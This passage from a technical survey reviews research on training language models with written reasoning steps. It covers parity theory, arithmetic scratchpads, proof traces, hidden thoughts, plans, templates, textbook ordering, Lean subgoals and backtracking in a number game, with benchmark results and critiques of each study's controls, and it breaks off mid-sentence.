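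Kim and Suzuki prove in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) that a transformer can learn parity from written-out steps in a single gradient update, using slightly more than d² examples for d input bits. Their setup makes the task easier because the rule for combining two bits is built into the network, which only has to learn which positions to attend to. With a polynomial number of examples, their lower bound for training on answers alone rules out success only within a certain small polynomial number of noisy gradient measurements. The exponential gap usually cited between the two methods requires an exponential number of examples.

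Their experiments show that the training method matters as well as the labels. On a task with 32 hidden positions among 64 bits, a model trained on answers alone made no progress. A second model had a target for every step but built each step on its own earlier outputs. It made fewer errors on the steps but never learned to predict the answer. A third model had the same targets but was given the correct earlier steps during training, and it solved the task. Ordinary next-token training on written solutions works the same way.

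In *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove that a simplified one-layer transformer can represent parity without written-out steps. Learning parity from answers alone, however, takes a number of examples exponential in the number of hidden positions when training has limited memory and makes only a constant number of passes over the data. With steps, the number of examples needed is nearly proportional to the length of the input.

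Without those limits on training, written-out steps are less necessary. On a task with six hidden positions among 20, Wen and colleagues repeated the same 10,000 examples up to 1,000 times. Almost all of their transformers eventually solved it from answers alone, whereas training with steps took five passes. More data didn't necessarily help the answer-only models, since one succeeded with 50,000 repeated examples but failed with a million.

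Parity is an extreme case, since partial knowledge of the rule is useless. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) analyzes more generally how the number of examples needed to learn a rule for producing one token after another depends on T, the length of the chain. If training shows the whole chain, there is an upper limit on that number that does not depend on T. If training shows only the final token, the number can grow in almost any way between not at all and in proportion to T, depending on the kind of rule, so for some rules a longer chain makes answers alone hardly any less adequate. The result assumes that the set of possible rules has finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how many different patterns they can fit, and it ignores the computing time needed to find the right rule.

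Steps help more when they always come in the same order. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) compares parity examples whose steps all follow one order with examples that each follow a random order. With 100 input bits and a single order, the number of examples needed hardly depended on how many of those bits determined the parity. With random orders, it grew nearly in proportion to that number, but training with steps was still better than training without them. Steps can also help when the parity depends on every bit, so there is no hidden subset to find. For this task, *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a much better learning guarantee with steps than without.

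These explanations are harder to test on ordinary mathematics, where nobody knows exactly which earlier tokens a step depends on. Wen and colleagues found that the language model Qwen2-7B concentrated its attention more narrowly when reading GSM8K problems with worked solutions than when reading them with only the answers. One would expect this if each step of the solution depended on a few earlier tokens, but the result does not show that the narrower attention made the model better at mathematics.

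### Rationales, scratchpads and sums

Developers were training models on written steps before these theorems existed. In 2017, Ling and colleagues trained a model on algebra word problems with written explanations called rationales. In 2021, Nye and colleagues trained transformers to write intermediate calculations in a "scratchpad" before answering. Wies and colleagues cite Nye and colleagues' result that accuracy on adding eight-digit numbers was above 99% with the scratchpad and about 35% without it.

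Arithmetic is a convenient test because one sum can take several forms:

> Plain: 128 + 367 = 495
>
> Reversed answer: 128 + 367 = 594
>
> Scratchpad: 8 + 7 = 15, write 5, carry 1. 2 + 6 + 1 = 9, write 9, carry 0. 1 + 3 + 0 = 4, write 4. Answer: 495

When a sum is written in the usual order, a model has to predict the leading digit of the answer first, and that digit depends on whether there is a carry from the columns to its right. Reversing the answer puts the units first, so each new digit depends on only two digits of the problem and one carry. A scratchpad also includes the carry in the text. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023), Lee and colleagues found that small models learned addition from fewer examples when the answer was reversed or the text included intermediate results. Reversing the answer adds no tokens, so its advantage cannot come from longer text. A scratchpad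 is several times as long as the plain sum, so a fixed number of training tokens would cover far fewer sums.

### When written steps make a model worse

Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, found that written-out steps were less useful on problems with more steps, the opposite of what we would expect if steps help a network do long calculations. They generated over 23 million statements in propositional logic, which deals with combinations of "and", "or", "not" and "implies", and used a program to write a proof that each one was true or false. They then fine-tuned existing language models to decide whether statements were true. One set of models learned to write the proof first, and the other learned to answer immediately. The models were trained on statements with proofs up to the median length and tested on statements with longer proofs.

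The title refers to the shape of a task. A round, boule-like task is broad, with many different statements of a given size, but fairly shallow, with short proofs. A baguette-like task is narrow and deep. The researchers used four families of statements:

- The broadest allowed every kind of logical statement.
- A second, also broad, used only "implies".
- The narrowest only required checking whether a given statement appeared in a list joined by "or".
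- The deepest, also fairly narrow, was about fitting pigeons into too few holes, which can require exponentially long proofs.

Models that wrote proofs usually did better on the two broad families, especially if they were larger, but models that answered immediately did better on the other two. On the pigeonhole problems, the 7-billion-parameter model was up to 50 percentage points more accurate when it didn't write a proof. The Qwen, Gemma and Llama models all showed the same pattern.

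Both sets of models trained on the same statements, so a difference in problems cannot explain the result. The proof-writing models also had far more tokens to learn from, which makes the cases where they did worse more striking. However, the four families do not vary depth and breadth independently, and none is both very broad and very deep, as competition mathematics arguably is. The proofs are also formal and fixed, so these models could not change how they write, as a model trained with reinforcement learning can.

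Tong and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on a simpler task that let them vary depth and breadth separately. Symbols form B separate chains of D symbols each, and the model must decide whether one symbol leads to another. As the number of chains grew, accuracy on longer distances fell in proportion to 1/B² for models that answered directly but stayed the same for models that first listed a chain. Greater depth favoured direct answers. Doubling the network's width doubled the greatest depth it could learn with direct answers but raised it by only about 40% with written chains.

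They explain this second result by dilution. In a longer trace, the one symbol that decides the answer is a smaller part of what the final prediction has to take into account. The Kempner Institute's *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), a summary for a wider audience, attributes the harm from long traces to dilution. The paper's claims about the logic problems are more cautious. On deep logic problems, an important failure was that the model kept writing and never reached an answer. The proof-writing models generally made fewer outright mistakes about which statements were true, so a better way of ending proofs might remove much of these models' disadvantage.

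### Learning intermediate steps without seeing them

A network can also do serial computation without writing words. It feeds its final internal vector back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. This vector, called a hidden thought, can carry an intermediate result just as a written step can. But the model has no text to copy hidden thoughts from, so it has to learn what to put in them.

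In *Learn Your Own Thoughts*, Gatmiry, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) train hidden thoughts from answers alone by ordering the problems from easy to hard. Each new stage brings slightly harder problems and allows one more hidden thought. In their main test, a model reads the links of two separate trees with identical shapes and 20 points each, then has to say which of two points is connected to a given start. The two points occupy the same position in their trees, so the model has to follow the links to do better than guessing, which would be right half the time.

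| Training | Accuracy | Passes over the data to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only, no thoughts | 48.3% | not reached |
| Answers only, no thoughts, easy to hard | 49.0% | not reached |
| Hidden thoughts, full difficulty from the start | 47.8% | not reached |
| Written shortest path | 63.5% | not reached |
| Hidden thoughts with a target for each one, easy to hard | 99.9% | 132 |
| Hidden thoughts, answers only, easy to hard | 99.9% | 51 |

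The model needed both the hidden thoughts and the ordering, but it learned faster without targets for the intermediate steps.

The low score for the written path is weaker evidence against written steps than it looks. That model did not have the benefit of the easy-to-hard ordering. The steps were also badly chosen for learning, because the model has to do most of the search to find which branch leads to the destination before it can write the first point on the path. Writing the path backwards from each candidate would probably have been easier, because every point in such a tree has at most one predecessor.

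It is also debatable how unsupervised the successful method is. Gatmiry and colleagues tested it on parity too, with ten hidden positions among 20 bits. At stage i, only the first i bits vary, and the others keep a value that doesn't affect the result. The answer at that stage is the running result that a written solution to the full problem would show after i bits. The model never sees a list of steps, but it sees the same intermediate results as answers to easier problems. To use this method on competition problems, somebody would have to find easier problems whose answers serve as steps towards harder ones.

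Tests on the trained network suggest that its thoughts act as running results. When the researchers replaced the early thoughts in the tree task with noise but restored the last one, the answer was still correct. When they let the noise affect the last thought, accuracy collapsed.

Other methods begin with written steps and gradually move them inside the network. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that this can work for parity, with successive layers taking over successive levels of pairs. *Thoughtbubbles* (2025) describes a network that learns to add hidden computation without extra supervision. Because this computation runs in parallel, it should help more with calculations that have many independent parts than with long series of dependent steps.

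### How large a step should be

Written-out steps can fail to help because each one is still too hard. In the theorem of Wies and colleagues, the bound on the number of updates grows polynomially with the number of steps but exponentially with the number of earlier results that a single step combines. Adding steps therefore usually takes fewer updates than making them larger. For example, with 16 hidden positions among 64 bits, combining two results per step takes 15 steps, and the first has about 2,000 possibilities. Combining four results per step takes only 5 steps, but the first has over 635,000 possibilities.

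A single missing step causes the same problem in one place. Suppose the 20-bit example leaves out the parity of positions 11 and 17. The last step then has to combine the first result with two unknown positions, and there are 1,330 ways to choose three items from the 21 available. If that parity is written out, the step that computes it has 210 possibilities and the last step has 231.

Leaving out steps does more harm on serial tasks, where each step depends on the one before. He and colleagues trained small transformers on a task like the one with the cups, varying the number of steps the models wrote. Only the models that wrote one step for every instruction solved it. Models that wrote no steps could handle short lists of instructions, and those with more layers could handle longer ones. How much a model can work out in a single step therefore depends on how many layers it has.

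Ordinary solutions rarely have an obvious smallest step. "4 × 2 × 12 ÷ 16 = 6" correctly solves the cookie problem and shows every operation, but it leaves the model to work out 8, 96 and 6 in one pass. A large model may do this easily, while a small one might learn more from seeing the three calculations written separately.

Using very small steps also has a drawback, because errors can accumulate. Wies and colleagues prove that the chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the chances of an error at each step, a guarantee that weakens as the chain grows. If each of 100 steps is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain is right 37% of the time. For models that build on their own outputs, Kim and Suzuki reduced this risk by arranging the steps in levels. With 32 hidden positions, an error could pass through at most five levels instead of 31 consecutive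 steps.

Shorter traces are not always better, however. In the task with chains of symbols, Tong and colleagues also tried a trace that stopped as soon as it reached the symbol in question. Training on this trace led to much worse generalisation than training on the longer one, which always listed the whole chain.

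## Stated subgoals, plans and section tags

A solution can show every step without explaining what the steps are for. In the divisibility problem, the prose solution reduces n⁵ to a lower power before the reader knows why a lower power would be useful. A writer can explain the purpose by naming subgoals, opening with a plan or marking off sections with tags. None of these adds a calculation, so the theorems about written steps give little reason to expect a benefit. They might still help by making the next step easier to predict, since far fewer continuations are plausible after a subgoal such as "find a fixed number that d must divide".

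Experiments rarely add such a label by itself, though. A plan also contains information about the method, and a stronger model has usually written it. If training on solutions with plans works better, the cause may be the label, the extra information or the additional text from a stronger model.

### Tags and interim conclusions

Sarwar, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Thoughts for Improved Reasoning and Context Pruning*, trained models on the same million long traces in two forms. One was the original text. For the other, a program cut each trace wherever a cue such as "Wait" or "Hmm" appeared and put tags around each piece to mark it as a "try". A larger model, Llama-70B-Instruct, then read the question, a little of the preceding text and the piece itself, and wrote a short "outcome" after it. Part of the divisibility solution might become:

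> Try: n⁵ leaves the same remainder as n², so n⁵ + n² + 1 leaves the same remainder as 2n² + 1. Subtracting 2d gives −(2n + 1).
>
> Outcome: d divides 2n + 1.

The outcome comes after the work, so it is a conclusion and not a subgoal.

Both versions contain the same problems and reasoning, but the structured version is about 15% longer because an average trace has about seven try blocks of 689 tokens, each followed by an outcome of 103 tokens. Sarwar and colleagues fine-tuned two models that could already write long traces. For one of them, they also tried a version with blank outcomes, which kept the tags and the length but replaced every token of the summaries with a meaningless symbol. Minerva Math and TheoremQA, in the table below, are sets of university-level questions.

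| Test | Llama-Nemotron-8B, raw | Blank outcomes | Full outcomes | Qwen2.5-7B, raw | Full outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 90.2 | 93.2 | 93.2 | 88.0 | 88.4 |
| Minerva Math | 48.2 | 52.2 | 53.3 | 45.1 | 46.3 |
| GSM8K | 90.4 | 90.0 | 91.3 | 92.9 | 91.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 60.9 | 62.4 | 61.9 | 55.0 | 57.8 |
| AMC 2023 | 92.5 | 95.0 | 97.5 | 75.0 | 87.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 60.0 | 56.7 | 63.3 | 33.3 | 53.3 |
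| TheoremQA | 55.0 | 56.1 | 54.9 | 55.8 | 56.5 |
| Average | 71.0 | 72.2 | 73.6 | 63.6 | 68.7 |

The Nemotron model gained 2.6 points on average and the Qwen model gained 5.1, which the paper gives as relative gains of 3.66% and 8.08%. About 90% of the Qwen model's gain comes from 11 problems, five on AMC and six on AIME. On the other five tests, it gained only 0.7 points on average. The Nemotron model's gain is spread more evenly, at about two points on those five tests.

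The blank outcomes produced nearly half of the Nemotron gain. Sarwar and colleagues suggest that the content of the summaries accounts for the rest, but the evidence for this is weak. Full outcomes beat blank ones by 1.4 points on average, and almost all of that difference comes from two AIME problems and one AMC problem. On the other five tests, the two versions are practically equal. The result also does not establish that the tags help, because the blank version adds extra tokens in which the model can compute as well as tags, and Pfau and colleagues showed that meaningless tokens can help on some tasks.

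Two more training sets, each tested over several runs, would show whether the tags and the summaries are both needed. One would keep the tags around the same pieces but leave out the outcome summaries. The other would keep the summaries as ordinary sentences without tags. If either set did as well as the full format, the part it leaves out would be unnecessary.

Even if tags don't improve accuracy, they let software delete a try block as soon as its outcome is written. Sarwar and colleagues fine-tuned the Nemotron model again so that it could not look back at finished try blocks, then removed those blocks while it solved problems, which cut the stored text by about 85%. Average accuracy fell from 73.6% to 67.2%, lower than after training on raw traces, and AIME accuracy fell from 63.3% to 46.7%. The model still solved most of the problems it could solve before, so the summaries must have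 held much of what later steps needed. Some of the losses probably came from cuts in the middle of a step, which left the summary incomplete.

Tags can also divide a solution by function. *Multilingual Reasoning via Self-training* (Ranaldi and Pucci, 2025) uses three sections for word problems in 11 languages: a formalisation with variables and equations, the reasoning, and the answer. Prompting GPT-4o to use this layout raised its average accuracy from 72.8% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning to 83.4%, but the same prompt lowered Llama-3-8B's average from 60.4% to 59.1%. Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on GPT-4o's solutions in this layout raised its accuracy to 63.6%, and repeated rounds of self-training raised it to 72.7%. The smaller model apparently had to learn the layout before it could benefit from it. But the main comparison does not include a model trained on GPT-4o's solutions without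 the sections, so some or all of the gain may have come from the mathematics in GPT-4o's solutions.

### Plans before the solution

Unlike an interim summary, a plan at the top of a solution forces the model to choose a method before it has any results, much as it has to predict the leading digit of a sum before it has worked out the carries. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Knowing What to Solve Before How*, try to make this choice easier by putting a "preplan" before the plan. The preplan names the type of problem, the useful tools, the constraints and the likely mistakes, but contains no calculation.

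One of their examples concerns the equation 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. If x and y are whole numbers from −100 to 100, a solution in their format could read:

> Preplan: Every term has degree two, so the expression may factor. Each factor would give a line of solutions, and a point on both lines must count only once.
>
> Plan: 1. Factor the expression. 2. Count the points on each line. 3. Subtract any shared points.
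>
> Execution: (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y) = 0. The lines contain 67 and 51 points and share the origin, so there are 117 solutions.

In the paper's version without a preplan, the solver uses the quadratic formula instead and finds only 84.

To make the training data, Qwen3-235B wrote a preplan for each problem and then a plan that followed it. DeepSeek-R1 solved the problem from the plan without seeing the preplan, and Qwen rearranged R1's work under the plan's headings, keeping only the final version of anything R1 had corrected. A filter removed solutions with wrong answers. To catch preplans in which Qwen had already started solving the problem, the filter also gave each preplan one point for each of six structural cues, including three or more equals signs, a number of three or more digits, and phrases such as "simplifies to". It discarded any preplan with more than two points, even if the answer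 was correct.

After fine-tuning four models on these solutions, Wang and Zhang used reinforcement learning with several rewards:

R = R_out + 0.1 R_adh + 0.3 R_fmt − 0.1 R_sty.

R_out rewards a correct answer and gives partial credit for a promising attempt. R_adh rewards a plan that follows the preplan, as judged by another language model. R_fmt rewards using the three sections in the right order, and R_sty penalizes calculating in the preplan.

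The full method gave the best result in 39 of 40 comparisons across four models, five tests and two ways of scoring. The table shows MATH-500 accuracy when each model answers each problem 16 times and its most common answer is taken as final. Plan-Tuning is an earlier method that trains models to write a plan but no preplan.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Plan-Tuning | Preplan, only R_out and R_fmt | Preplan, all rewards |
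|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 96.0 | 96.6 | 96.2 | 93.4 | 97.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.6 | 83.8 | 84.0 | 82.2 | 84.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 87.0 | 86.8 | 87.6 | 86.4 | 88.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.2 | 59.6 | 60.2 | 63.8 | 65.8 |

Longer answers do not explain the gains, because the models with preplans wrote shorter answers on MATH-500 than those trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. For Qwen2.5-7B, the answers were 1,470 tokens long with preplans and 3,020 with ordinary reinforcement learning.

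Wang and Zhang's preplan was useful mainly in combination with other rewards, which the competing methods did not have. In their ablation with rewards only for the outcome and the format, three of the four models did worse on MATH-500 than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Qwen3-4B scored 46.7% on AIME 2025, down from 60.0% before any training. These results contradict Wang and Zhang, who argue that their method differs from the others by its preplan and that its advantage therefore isolates the preplan's effect. A fairer test would give similar rewards to a model that writes only a plan and then follows it.

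Another experiment shows that the trained models use their preplans. When Wang and Zhang replaced each preplan with one from a different problem, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 97.2% to 46.8%, and Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 84.8% to 27.8%. A generic preplan with no information about the problem lowered the four models' scores by only 2 to 6 points, so a misleading preplan hurt much more than a good one helped. A risk of training a model to follow plans is that it may also follow bad ones.

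### Solution templates

A more abstract plan could fit many problems. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Structured Templates Facilitate LLMs in Tackling Harder Tasks?*, had a language model condense worked solutions into short templates. For the hypotenuse of a right triangle, the template is "square each leg, sum the squares, take the square root". Like the templates in *Parrot Mind*, it leaves out the numbers.

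They tested three uses of templates with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. In the simplest, a template followed each solution in the fine-tuning data, and its tokens counted more than the others in the loss. The extra weight declined over T training steps according to

w(t) = w₀ − (w₀ − 1)t/T,

so by the end all tokens counted equally. The ablation for this stage is the cleanest test of templates as training text. Dynamic En is the researchers' own set of questions on mathematics, physics and chemistry.

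| Model | GSM8K | Dynamic En |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 78.6 | 54.2 |
| Solutions without templates | 81.9 | 52.0 |
| Solutions with templates | 80.4 | 53.4 |
| Solutions with templates, extra weight | 80.9 | 53.7 |

Training on the solutions alone gave the best result on GSM8K, and adding templates lowered it. Templates helped on Dynamic En, but they recovered only part, though most, of the performance that fine-tuning had lost.

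In another experiment, a small model wrote a template for each problem, which was added to the original model's prompt. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 78.6% to 73.8%, and the average response shrank from 1,250 tokens to 470. The model seems to have followed the template and stopped, without doing its usual extra reasoning. On AIME 2024, where responses stayed about the same length, accuracy rose from 28.3% to 32.7%. This is an average over eight runs, but the gain is smaller than the original model's standard deviation between runs (5.9 points).

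The full method put a template at the start of each solution, fine-tuned the model on 3,843 such examples and then applied reinforcement learning to 20,000 problems. Fine-tuning lowered the model's MATH-500 score from 83.1% to 79.8%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 84.2%. The final model scored 84.8% on GSM8K. Yang and colleagues did not report results for the same reinforcement learning without templates, so it is unclear what the templates contributed.

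Their paper also reports that training on up to 100,000 variations of a hard problem, all generated from one template, made the model worse at AIME. GPT-4 judged most of the generated problems to be easier than the originals. The decline may have come from the easy problems, the repetition of one method, or both.

### The organisation of a textbook

Textbooks order results so that later proofs can use earlier ones, but training sets usually reduce textbooks to separate problems and answers. Fang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks*, built TOME-Math, which keeps more of this organisation. It has 380,292 questions with answers, mostly proofs, from 2,118 university-level textbooks and similar works.

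The collection preserves structure at three levels. Each record keeps its chapter and its place in the book's sequence. A proof links to the earlier results it uses and to "gap questions", which are separate questions about steps the proof leaves out and make up 46% of the collection. The chapter order and the gap questions together supply a curriculum, an order in which to train on the records.

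Reinhard Diestel's *Graph Theory* skips a small step in its proof that the number of vertices of odd degree is always even. The proof relies on the fact that the degrees add up to an even number. The TOME-Math record adds that even degrees do not affect whether the sum is even, so there must be an even number of odd ones. To make gap questions, one model looked for such omissions and another turned each into a self-contained statement with its own proof. Filters then discarded about four-fifths of the candidates.

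The best evidence about organisation comes from training on the same records in different orders. Fang and colleagues did this with a 30-billion-parameter base model in six subjects and tested it on 300 exercises from books not in the training data. The scores below are the percentage of exercises the model solved at least once in 16 attempts.

| Order of training | 0.75 million tokens | 1.8 million | 2.4 million |
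|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 41.0 | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| Last chapters first, gap questions first in each stage | 39.7 | 41.6 | 42.4 |
| Book order, question types mixed | 43.0 | 47.1 | 49.4 |
| Book order, gap questions first in each stage | 45.4 | 49.0 | 50.9 |

Book order with gap questions first performed best of the four orderings in every subject at every training-set size. Only the order changed, so better problems, a better teacher or longer text cannot explain the difference. The 18 comparisons are not independent, because the larger training sets contain the smaller ones and each subject has only 50 test exercises, but six subjects would be unlikely to agree by chance. It is less clear why this order helps. Earlier results may make later proofs easier to learn, or the model may benefit from reading the most advanced material last.

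Another language model graded the proofs, reviewing each one eight times, and rejected any proof it objected to even once. Human mathematicians checked its grading and found that about 9% of accepted proofs were wrong and 18% of rejected ones were right. These errors affect the absolute scores but probably not the ranking, since the same grader judged every version.

In training on the full collection, putting gap questions first accounted for nearly all of the benefit of ordering, and chapter order for almost none, the reverse of the result in the smaller experiments. With a single attempt per exercise, the complete method solved 43.9% of the exercises. Mixing the question types within each stage lowered this to 40.1%, and shuffling everything lowered it to 39.9%. The paper calls chapter order the main factor in one place and gap-first ordering in another. The difference in scoring between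 the experiments may explain part of the reversal, and the margins of error for scores in this range are about five points. Leaving out the gap questions altogether gave 38.7%, but that also removes a large part of the training text.

Book organisation can help without any training. Fang and colleagues gave the untrained model extracts from the exercise's own textbook, all under the same length limit. The model solved 13.3% of the exercises with no extract, 14.0% with random extracts, 14.7% with extracts from the same or earlier chapters, and 15.5% with results chosen by chapter position and dependency links. Adding gap questions raised this to 17.4%. The links did slightly better than a random choice, but the gap questions gave the largest single improvement, and they contain new text by recent language models as well as structure from the book.

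The model averaged 45.8% over six tests after training on TOME-Math, compared with 29.2% before training and 41.1% after training on MathInstruct, the best of three public collections. This comparison is of little use for judging structure, because TOME-Math also has more than twice as many tokens as MathInstruct, covers more advanced subjects and has different teachers. At a fixed number of tokens, using 16 books instead of 8 raised scores by 3.3 points on average, so variety matters as well as order.

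### Subgoals that a computer can check

A reader has to understand the mathematics to be sure that a subgoal stated in ordinary prose is true, or that reaching it will solve the problem. A fixed layout makes automatic checking easier. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) describes models that learn to put each claim in a predictable place, for example when analysing a chess position, so that a simple program can find the claims and check them. In a formal language such as Lean, a program can check every step of a proof.

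Lean has a convenient way to write a subgoal. The word "have" introduces an intermediate statement, and "sorry" takes the place of a missing proof. Part of the divisibility solution could look like this, where the vertical bar means "divides":

```
theorem divides_three (n : ℤ)
    (h : n^2 + n + 1 ∣ n^5 + n^2 + 1) :
    n^2 + n + 1 ∣ 3 := by
  have h1 : n^2 + n + 1 ∣ 2*n + 1 := by sorry
  have h2 : 4*(n^2 + n + 1) = (2*n + 1)^2 + 3 := by sorry
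  have h3 : n^2 + n + 1 ∣ 3 := by sorry
  exact h3
```

A prover can now work on h1, h2 and h3 as separate theorems. h3 is easy with h1 and h2 as assumptions, because a number that divides both 4(n² + n + 1) and (2n + 1)² must divide their difference, but without them it is as hard as the original theorem. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026), a system for proving that programs are correct, splits theorems in several other ways. For example, it can prove A = D by proving A = B, B = C and C = D, or treat the cases of a proof as separate lemmas.

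Lean accepts this sketch with a warning about the missing proofs. It would also accept a false subgoal, such as "n² + n + 1 divides n", as long as "sorry" stood in for its proof. A subgoal can therefore be well formed but impossible to prove, and *MechMath* (2026) checks well-formedness and provability separately. Only a proof without "sorry" establishes that the subgoals were true and sufficient.

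In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) used this method to make training data. DeepSeek-V3, a large general-purpose model, reasoned about a theorem in ordinary language and wrote a sketch with subgoals. A 7-billion-parameter prover then tried to prove the subgoals. The researchers kept theorems that the small prover could not prove in one piece but could prove through the subgoals. They joined each proof to V3's informal reasoning, which gave them a few hundred examples of an explained plan followed by a verified proof. The subgoals also became easier training problems, with and without the earlier subgoals as assumptions.

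The researchers fine-tuned a 671-billion-parameter model on this and other data, then trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding every proof that Lean accepted. The model's proofs often left out the lemmas in its plan, so early in the reinforcement learning they also penalised these omissions. They report that this improved accuracy on complex theorems, but give no figures.

The finished model can either reason and plan before it writes a proof or write the proof directly. On miniF2F, a set of competition problems in Lean, it proved 82.4% of the theorems within 32 attempts when it planned first and 73.8% when it did not. With one attempt the gap was smaller, 61.9% compared with 59.5%. Planning also made the responses about nine times as long, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the subgoals and how much from the additional reasoning. On the harder PutnamBench, planning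 raised the large model's total from 16 to 49 of 658 problems but lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's from 23 to 11. Ren and colleagues found that when the small model wrote proofs directly, it often used a technique for finite sets that solved some problems the large model could not.

None of these results compares training with subgoals to the same training without them. The strongest evidence for splitting proofs comes from how the data were made, because the small prover could prove each selected theorem only after V3 had divided it into parts. But V3 also supplied the hardest idea each time, so the success shows the value of a good plan from a stronger model more than that of a particular format.

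Later systems have extended the method. MechMath replaces the failed parts of a proof with "sorry" and turns each into a new subgoal. *DreamProver* (2026) also extracts each missing proof as a separate theorem, along with the context it needs. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses Lean's checks of both individual proof commands and the whole proof, so a model can be rewarded for valid steps in an unfinished proof. The whole-proof check is still necessary because a valid step may not help complete the proof.

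Models may not need special training on formal proofs. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), general-purpose models with access to Lean's tools are now competitive with specialised provers on standard tests, without further training.

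## Checking and backtracking in the training text

A published solution usually omits the writer's failed attempts and the checks that found the errors in them. Long reasoning traces keep both, so a model trained on them might learn to notice and repair its own errors. It might also learn to make more errors, because next-token training raises the probability of the wrong steps along with the right ones.

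### Four behaviours in a number game

Much of the interest in training text that contains checking and backtracking comes from *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025), which investigates why reinforcement learning improves some models far more than others. The experiments use Countdown, a game in which the player combines a few numbers with the four basic operations to reach a target. For example, the player can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The game requires search but hardly any mathematical knowledge.

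They looked for four behaviours in the models' traces:

- Verification compares a result with what the problem requires: "25 + 30 − 3 − 4 = 48, which is not 32."
- Backtracking gives up an approach and returns to an earlier point: "Adding 25 and 30 gives too much, so I'll subtract them instead."
- Subgoal setting names an intermediate target: "First make 8 from 25, 30 and 3."
- Backward chaining starts from the goal and looks for something that would produce it: "32 is 8 × 4, so the other three numbers have to make 8."

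The last two overlap in this puzzle, because working backwards from 32 produces the subgoal of 8. GPT-4o-mini counted the behaviours, so the counts have the usual uncertainty of model-generated labels.

Gandhi and colleagues applied the same reinforcement learning to Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which both started with low scores. After about 30 of the 250 training steps, Qwen began to write much longer responses and solve more puzzles. It finished at about 60%, and Llama at about 30%. Qwen's improvement coincided with a rise in verification and backtracking, which Llama rarely showed. Even before this training, Qwen used all four behaviours more often than Llama-3.2-3B or the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. Gandhi and colleagues propose that Llama improved less because reinforcement learning can only strengthen a behaviour that already appears in some successful attempts.

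Later in training, Qwen wrote fewer comments such as "which is too high" and just tried one combination after another until it found the answer. A model can therefore keep searching while its text shows fewer signs of checking.

### Priming before reinforcement learning

Qwen and Llama differ in many ways, so the comparison does not show that the four behaviours caused the gap. To test whether they did, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 Countdown solutions before repeating the reinforcement learning, a step they called priming. They prepared seven sets of solutions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote five of them, with instructions to use only certain behaviours: backtracking alone, backtracking with each of the other three, or all four. The other two sets were controls, one with empty traces and one with placeholder tokens matching the length of the traces in the all-four set. They also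 made a version of the all-four set that contained only solutions with wrong answers.

Priming Llama with the behaviours brought it to Qwen's level or above. With either control, Llama reached only about 30–35%, roughly the same as without priming, so extra length alone was not enough. Priming with the wrong solutions worked as well as priming with the right ones. This makes sense if priming mainly teaches a way of searching, because reinforcement learning then rewards the searches that succeed.

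All five sets that Claude wrote include backtracking, so the experiment cannot show whether verification or subgoals would have helped without it. The experiment also had no set of ordinary solutions that go straight to the answer. The placeholder text contains no calculations, so perhaps any sensible text about the puzzle would have helped Llama.

This worry is reasonable because other experiments show that untreated Llama models can fail at reinforcement learning for very basic reasons. During training on mathematics problems in *OctoThinker* (2025), Llama-3.2-3B typically wrote an empty answer box and then repeated itself until it reached the length limit. According to *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025), Llama 3 base models gave such inconsistent answers that reinforcement learning did not work without fine-tuning first.

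### Rewritten web pages

The priming solutions were all about Countdown, so Gandhi and colleagues tried more general mathematical text. They used Qwen-2.5-32B to look for the four behaviours in 200,000 documents from OpenWebMath and FineMath, two collections of mathematical web pages. Backtracking and verification were rare. They then sorted OpenWebMath documents into one group that showed the behaviours and another that showed almost none.

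Qwen-2.5-32B rewrote each document in both groups as a question, a first-person train of thought and an answer. Each finished set had 8.3 million tokens. Llama matched Qwen-2.5-3B after further pretraining on the set with the behaviours and then reinforcement learning on Countdown. With the control set instead, it improved only a little, and its traces resembled those of the original Llama.

This control is much better than the placeholders. Both sets contained the same amount of real mathematics, in the same layout and written by the same stronger model, so none of these factors can explain the difference.

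Even with the control, the rewriting model may have added behaviours that were not in the original documents. The main text describes the rewriting as preserving the documents' content, but according to the appendix, the instructions for the first set required Qwen-2.5-32B to include the target behaviours, while those for the control set did not. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that training on text with these behaviours helps than that such text can be found on the web. The two groups of documents may also have differed in subject or difficulty. Rewriting every document twice, with and without the behaviours, would have avoided both problems. The final test was still a single number game, which provides little evidence about performance in algebra or geometry.

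### Mistakes followed by corrections

An earlier study had tested training on mistakes under tighter control. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, pretrained models on computer-generated word problems in which some quantities depend on others. The models' most common error was to start calculating a quantity before they had worked out everything it depends on. A program inserted errors of this kind into the training solutions, each followed by a marker that means "go back". With such an error, the solution to the cookie problem would be:

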